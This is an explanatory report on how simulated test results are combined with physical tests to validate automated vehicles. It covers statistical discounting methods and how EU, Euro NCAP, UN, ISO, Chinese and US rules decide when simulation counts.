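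Simulated results can be combined with physical test results by giving them a weight, *a*, between 0 and 1. Setting *a* to 1 pools the data, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulation. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) explains the equivalent settings for medical trials. When each run is scored pass or fail, a simulated run counts as a fraction *a* of a physical run.

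In the near-miss example, a value of 0.02 makes the 10,000 simulated runs count as 200, with 14 near misses. Adding the 200 physical runs gives 34 near misses in 400, or 8.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 11%. The matched runs had suggested that the simulator's rate was too low and the true rate was about 11%. Discounting instead moves the estimate down towards the simulator's 7%, because it gives the simulator's error less weight but does not correct it.

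Discounting can still be worthwhile if the error is small. If the true near-miss rate is 9%, discounting reduces the typical error from 2.0 percentage points to 1.4. If the true rate is 11%, it increases the error slightly, from 2.2 to 2.3. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) proves a similar condition for a method that uses simulators to weight each real robot trial. The method beats a plain average only if it reduces variance by more than the square of the bias it adds.

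The hard part is choosing the weight a. According to *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026), how much to borrow has been an open question since statisticians introduced the method. One approach estimates a from the data, but *ANPP* (2024) cites a proof that, with a common version of this approach, a eventually falls to zero if the two sources differ at all. A large simulation that is only slightly wrong could then contribute nothing.

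*Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* describes a compromise for trials that add virtual patients to real ones. The virtual patients' weight rises with their similarity to the real results, up to a fixed limit. The scheme penalizes a model less for predicting too many failures than for predicting too few. A similar rule would suit driving, where a simulator that exaggerates danger is safer to rely on. However, similarity is a poor guide when crashes are rare, because a small set of physical runs will probably contain none, and the simulation could then get the maximum weight when there is least evidence to support it.

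### Simulation as prior confidence

Simulation results can also inform a general prior belief that the car is probably safe. When road tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on this prior, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns. The paper proposes conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only a limited belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some goal. The method uses the least favourable prior that fits this belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) treats failure-free simulated driving as one source of such confidence.

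Suppose assessors have confidence c that the crash probability in a cut-in is at most ε, and want to show that it is below p. After n physical cut-ins without a crash, their confidence in that claim is at least

c(1 − ε)ⁿ / (c(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ)

If ε is one in 10,000 and p is one in 500, a team that starts with 90% confidence needs 393 crash-free cut-ins to reach 95%. The standard calculation without a prior requires about 1,500. A team that starts with 70% confidence needs about 1,100, so most of the reduction depends on whether the simulations justify 90%, which they don't if the simulator misses the brake delay.

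### Enough matched tests, and an error that stays the same

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed ways to reduce road testing for driver assistance and automated driving. They found that every method had missing steps or other serious shortcomings, and that none could fully replace road tests. For the methods that correct simulated results, much of the difficulty is in measuring the simulator's error.

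Measuring a simulator's error on rare crashes requires many matched tests. In the earlier pooling example, the car crashes in one cut-in out of 500, and the simulator reproduces half of those crashes. If every simulated crash also happens in reality, the simulator will be wrong in only one matched pair in 1,000. A team with 200 matched runs has an 82% chance of seeing no difference. In that case, the prediction-powered estimate would equal the simulator's crash probability, and the usual confidence interval would include no uncertainty about the correction.

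To estimate the crash probability to within 0.0005, the team would need about 15,400 matched cut-ins, compared with 30,700 physical ones without simulation. At 25 track runs a day, the matched cut-ins would take more than 600 days. The team can reduce the number by concentrating on dangerous cut-ins and weighting the results, as in accelerated evaluation. Measuring the smallest gap instead of counting crashes also provides more information per run, but the team must then assume that errors in ordinary gaps are a guide to errors near a collision.

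The simulator's error also has to stay the same, or change predictably, where the team has no physical tests. If the simulator omits a brake delay of 0.1 seconds, it overstates the remaining gap by half a metre at a closing speed of 5 m/s and by 1.5 metres at 15 m/s. Suppose the team runs matched tests only at 5 m/s and subtracts half a metre from every simulated gap. A simulated cut-in at 15 m/s that ends with one metre to spare will still look safe after the correction, but the real car will crash.

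Co-Kriging would show more uncertainty at 15 m/s, but possibly not enough. It uses the matched tests to estimate how much the error varies, and in those tests, which used a single closing speed, the error hardly varied. Luo and colleagues' method has a related limit, since the results used for the final correction must come from the conditions in which the car will drive.

A team can partly check for this problem by holding back some of its matched tests. For example, it could fit the correction to closing speeds up to 10 m/s and see whether the correction predicts the physical results at 15 m/s. If it doesn't, the team needs more physical tests at the higher speeds or a better brake model. Badithela and colleagues suggest concentrating physical tests where the simulator and reality differ most, but they leave this for future work.

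## How regulators and standards bodies decide when simulation counts

Before accepting simulated results, an authority needs evidence that the simulator is accurate enough for the purpose. Engineers call the procedure for producing this evidence "qualification". It assesses the simulator rather than the car. If a real car hits a pedestrian dummy at 5 m/s and the simulated car hits it at 5.4 m/s, the simulator may well qualify, even though the car has failed the test.

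Current rules differ mainly in who decides how accurate the simulator has to be. EU law lets the carmaker propose limits and defend them, while Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for consumers, publishes its own numerical limits.

### The EU rules for fully automated vehicles

Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, a carmaker can use simulation, track tests and road tests to get a fully automated vehicle approved, but approval may not rest on simulation alone. The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, as far as they fit the car's operational design domain (ODD). The track tests include a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist dummy crossing at 15 km/h, and a car ahead that brakes at 6 m/s² or more until it stops. The road tests include driving through junctions, roundabouts and roadworks.

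One track test checks that the car does not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid. A simulator that skips sensing could not reveal this kind of unnecessary hard braking, because it would never send the planner a false report of an obstacle.

The requirements for the simulator itself are in Part 4 of Annex III, which is available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website. They apply to the whole toolchain, meaning all the simulation programs a carmaker uses together. The authority considers five properties:

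- capability: what the toolchain can do and what risks come with using it
- accuracy: how well it reproduces the data it is supposed to match
- correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are
- usability: what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: how well it suits the ADS and the ODD

Carmakers provide evidence on five factors that affect these properties. The last column of the table applies each factor to the wet-road cut-in from earlier sections:

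| Factor | What the carmaker has to provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Management | A stored copy of every version used for approval, with each result traceable to its version | Which brake model produced the 1.7-metre gap |
| Team | Evidence that the people who check and use the toolchain have the right skills | Engineers who know that the tyre model covers wet asphalt but not ice |
| Analysis and description | Assumptions, limitations, sources of uncertainty and the range of settings covered | Closing speeds up to 10 m/s |
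| Origin of the data | Records of the data used to adjust and check the models | Braking measurements from a wet track |
| Verification, validation and uncertainty | Checks of the code, comparisons with reality and an estimate of the remaining error | Simulated and real gaps in the same cut-ins |

For verification, the carmaker looks for programming errors, estimates rounding and time-step errors, and varies the inputs to find which matter most. In the wet-road cut-in, reducing the braking from 6 to 5.5 m/s² shortens the remaining gap by 0.8 metres, and a delay of 0.05 seconds shortens it by another 0.5 metres. Both inputs therefore need careful measurement.

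Validation compares the toolchain with the real world. The regulation sets no numerical limit for the difference. The carmaker chooses what to compare, such as speeds or when braking starts, and must justify the difference it considers acceptable. It can validate individual models, the vehicle model, the sensor system, the integrated system, or any combination. On this wording, a carmaker could validate its lidar model and its brake model separately and miss a delay between detection and braking. The authority is allowed but not required to carry out physical tests of the complete toolchain to look for such errors.

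The carmaker also has to work out how uncertainty in the inputs and models affects the results, and add a safety margin where necessary. Suppose measurements show only that the car brakes at between 5.5 and 6.5 m/s² and responds up to 0.05 seconds late. The simulated gap of 1.7 metres could then be as small as 0.4 metres in reality. At this closing speed, a cautious carmaker would count a simulated cut-in as a pass only if it left at least 1.3 metres. The margin covers only the errors the carmaker knows about, so it would be too small if the brakes had a further delay that nobody had noticed.

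If a model includes random variation, the carmaker has to state how much the results vary and be able to repeat a run exactly. Repeating a run exactly could be a problem with a simulator like CARLA, which doesn't always give the same result twice.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but left Part 4 unchanged. It added requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The aim is to let carmakers sell such cars in unlimited numbers, whereas the existing scheme limits driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year.

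### Euro NCAP's numerical limits

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) shows how an assessor can check a carmaker's simulations. Its procedure, for use from January 2026, applies to features such as automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars, not to self-driving cars.

Each scenario has a grid of test cases. For a stationary car ahead, the grid combines five speeds, from 10 to 50 km/h, with seven amounts of overlap between the two cars, making 35 cells. The carmaker first runs some of these cells both in simulation and on a track, including marked cells at the corners of the grid. It then uses simulation to predict colour-coded results for the cells. Euro NCAP picks cells at random, tests them with a real car and compares the measurements with the carmaker's simulations. If the measurements and simulations don't match well enough, the carmaker may get to run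 its simulations again.

One comparison covers the whole braking curve. A formula from an ISO standard scores how closely the simulated deceleration follows the real one, and the score has to be at least 0.5. Other limits apply to single measurements:

| Group of scenarios | Time to collision when braking starts | Time to collision at the warning | Remaining distance | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
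| Obstacle in the same lane | ±0.2 s | ±0.2 s | ±1.0 m | ±1.0 m/s |
| Turning across traffic | ±0.2 s | ±0.2 s | No limit | ±1.0 m/s |
| Crossing traffic or pedestrians | ±0.25 s | ±0.5 s | No limit | ±1.0 m/s |

For systems that steer the car back into its lane, the distance to the lane edge may differ by up to 0.2 metres. Euro NCAP will reject the simulations for a group unless at least 75% of its checks in that group meet the criteria.

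In version 1.0 of the protocol, from March 2025, the 0.5 score and all the limits in the table are in square brackets, which means Euro NCAP still had to confirm them with more data. The 75% rule is not in brackets. Carmakers should check the current version before relying on the bracketed figures.

A simulation can meet these limits and still give the wrong verdict. Suppose a car approaches a stationary car at 10 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s², so it needs 8.3 metres to stop. In simulation it starts braking 9.2 metres away and stops with 0.9 metres to spare. The real car reacts 0.09 seconds later and hits the stationary car at about 0.6 m/s. All three differences are within the limits, even though only the real car crashed. However, the simulation could miss only a light bump, because an impact above 1 m/s would have broken the limit on impact speed.

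Timing errors are harder to detect in the protocol's "extended range" of test cases, where only the curve score applies. Before scoring, Euro NCAP shifts the simulated curve so that braking starts at the same moment in both tests. A simulation in which the car brakes half a second too early can therefore still score highly.

The 75% rule also gives limited protection against inaccurate simulators when there are few checks. Suppose Euro NCAP makes eight checks in a group, so at least six have to match. A simulator that matches reality in 90% of cells would pass 96% of the time, and one that matches in 60% would pass 32% of the time.

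The protocol lets carmakers assume "perfect perception". The software detects a virtual object with complete certainty as soon as the object is where the physical sensors would classify it, given their position, viewing angle and range. The simulation therefore can't show whether the car would overlook a pedestrian in dark clothes, mistake a shadow for an obstacle or lose sight of a cyclist in spray. In the small-car experiment, giving the modular system exact positions hid its failures.

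Euro NCAP's physical checks use real sensors, so they can reveal a perception fault in the cells it selects. For the other cells, the carmaker's prediction depends on the sensors working equally well. The virtual model's software only has to be "similar" to the car's, and the model of the car's motion can be simplified.

### The UN regulation and its global counterpart

In June 2026, the United Nations forum on vehicle rules, WP.29, approved two texts on automated driving: UN Regulation No. 185 and a global technical regulation. No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognize each other's vehicle approvals. Members of a separate 1998 agreement, including the United States and China, are expected to start the process of adopting the global regulation's requirements domestically.

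According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), carmakers must use simulation, track tests and real-world trials to show that an automated driving system (ADS) is safe and follows traffic rules. The test environments, including virtual ones, must meet credibility criteria. Carmakers must also have an audited safety management system and monitor the cars after release. UN Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

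A late amendment to the global regulation, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires carmakers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. For the wet-road cut-in, a carmaker might state that its toolchain covers closing speeds up to 10 m/s and does not model spray. An assessor could then reject a passing result simulated at 15 m/s because that speed is outside the stated scope, without proving the result wrong.

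The role of the authority's own tests is less settled. In *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley analyses the draft global regulation and expects authorities to assess the test environments. It says they may require demonstrations, audits or additional tests. The same late amendment clarified that the detailed provisions on confirmatory track testing apply when such testing is "conducted or required", which suggests authorities need not do it in every case.

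Several proposals from April 2026 would explain or change how this works under No. 185:

- The European Commission proposed that authorities could do their confirmatory tests in simulation, within the toolchain's scope and capability, as GlobalAutoRegs reports.
- SAE International, an engineers' association, proposed that confirmatory tests should verify the accuracy of the carmaker's own tests, except for road tests that nobody can repeat exactly, according to GlobalAutoRegs.
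- SAE also proposed that authorities could name scenarios missing from the carmaker's evidence and ask for tests of them, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The last proposal would help most with simulator errors, especially if the authority could require physical tests. If the authority repeated a test in the carmaker's own simulator, it could find a reporting mistake, but it would miss the same brake delay if the simulator left that out.

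Assessors also still lack common guidance. The document on interpreting both texts is a draft that WP.29 may adopt in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

### What is legally in force

The global regulation has formally existed since 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists twelve members of the 1998 agreement that voted for it, including the EU, China, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and three that abstained. The vote does not by itself change any country's law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that members are expected to start incorporating part or all of the text into their own rules. A member that decides it can't must tell WP.29 why in writing.

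No. 185 was still a draft in early December 2026, despite the June vote. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave members of the 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them do, and it will enter into force on the day of its adoption, probably at the end of January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gave January 2027. UN News had expected the new rules to take effect about a month after the June vote, which does not fit the notice for No. 185.

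A country that objects will not be bound by the regulation, even if it is adopted. Members can also agree to the regulation but announce that they will not start applying it on the day it takes effect.

### The ISO specification for simulation

In November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had published a common method for showing that virtual test results can be trusted. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil led the work. The document, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish more quickly than a full standard.

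The specification divides credibility into three levels: the simulator's performance, the process used to develop it and the way people use it. In the brake example, a simulator might correctly predict the gap in ten cut-ins on a wet track, which would be evidence of good performance. That evidence would be much weaker if the developers had tuned the brake model on those same ten runs, which would be a problem with the development process. If a tester used the simulator for a cut-in on ice, that use would make the result doubtful, even if the developers had done their work well.

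ISO documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. A developer that follows them could prepare its evidence once and present it to several authorities in the same form, but each authority would still have to decide how much error to accept.

### China and the United States

China helped write the global regulation, its industry ministry announced (*China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*, People's Daily, 2026). China's national counterpart is a mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026. In January 2026 a Chinese delegate told a UN working party that the national regulation was based on the global draft, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A developer whose evidence satisfies the global regulation may therefore need more evidence to sell the same car in China.

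In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, so no federal authority has to approve a simulator before a car goes on sale. The law requires these standards to be objective and measurable. They were written for conventional vehicles, and NHTSA has examined 81 of them to see how they could apply to new designs with automated driving.

A developer can therefore decide how much to rely on simulation before release, although states have their own rules for road testing. Federal regulators also rely on information collected after release. In 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to collect crash reports on automated vehicles for another three years, with simpler requirements that focus more on safety-critical information.

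The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the American car industry, supported the global regulation but objected to its draft rules on simulation. It called the rules extremely prescriptive because they cover even the qualifications of individual staff. It also complained that they set no benchmark for "sufficient" validation and that testing might therefore never end.

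The second complaint is stronger because, without a benchmark, two assessors can reach different decisions on the same evidence. However, Euro NCAP can set numerical limits because it tests a few functions on fixed grids, and nobody has a comparable grid for a car that drives through a whole city. Staff qualifications also matter, because a simulator that is accurate for a wet track can still give misleading results when someone uses it for ice.

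### Cases that nobody checked

The main objection to all these rules is that a simulator can match reality in every case someone checks and still be wrong in others. The brake delay in the previous section, for example, did more harm at closing speeds the team had not checked. Sensor models, tyre models and simulated drivers can all have errors that appear only under certain conditions.

The EU regulation addresses this problem in a single clause, which requires the carmaker's validation scenarios to be sufficient for the toolchain to "perform in the same manner" in scenarios outside the validation scope. The clause gives no method for showing that they are sufficient.

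A more practical answer is to restrict the conditions in which the carmaker may use the simulator. Under the EU rules, the credibility assessment defines these conditions, and the global regulation's requirement to document limitations serves a similar purpose. A carmaker that has checked its simulator only at closing speeds up to 10 m/s would have to test a real car at 15 m/s or extend its checks. This works only for conditions that the carmaker has thought to list, so it would not have helped with the San Francisco power cut unless someone had recorded working traffic lights as an assumption.

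Even inside the permitted range, most cases remain unchecked. Euro NCAP asks carmakers to check the corners of a grid, so that the other cells lie between known results. A grid with three variables, such as speed, gap and closing speed, has 8 corners, but one with ten has 1,024. Testing each of those once would take about 41 days at the 25 track runs a day that Fremont and colleagues managed. A simulation that matches the track at every corner may still be wrong in the middle. A car might brake in one corner case and steer around the obstacle in another, and somewhere between them a small simulation error could change which it does.

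Random checks are better evidence about the unchecked cells, because the carmaker can't prepare for particular ones. But if eight random checks all match, an assessor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 31% of cells would fail to match. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 checks without a mismatch. Either result would apply only to that grid, with the same dummies and test conditions.

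Physics can reduce the number of tests needed for some parts of the simulator. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so measurements at a few speeds can support a prediction at another, provided the tyres and brakes behave in the same way. No comparable formula exists for a neural network that interprets camera images. The small-car experiment showed that such a network can fail every real run after passing every simulated one. A qualification procedure that assumes perfect perception therefore leaves out the part of the system that is harder to predict.

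The rules also rely on checks after release. EU carmakers must notify authorities without delay of any collision that happens while the ADS is engaged and leaves someone needing medical assistance. They must also report on the system's safety every year. These reports can reveal errors that earlier checks missed, but only once the cars are in traffic, which is why Eriksson objects that the public become test subjects.

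Regulators are considering simulation as an alternative to physical tests in other vehicle regulations. At a workshop in May 2026, a majority wanted to base the new provisions on the automated-driving rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026). A later status report on GlobalAutoRegs lists the qualifications of authorities, credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins as open questions. Participants have proposed another workshop in January. In the wet-road cut-in, the required safety margin would determine whether a simulated gap of one metre counts as a pass.
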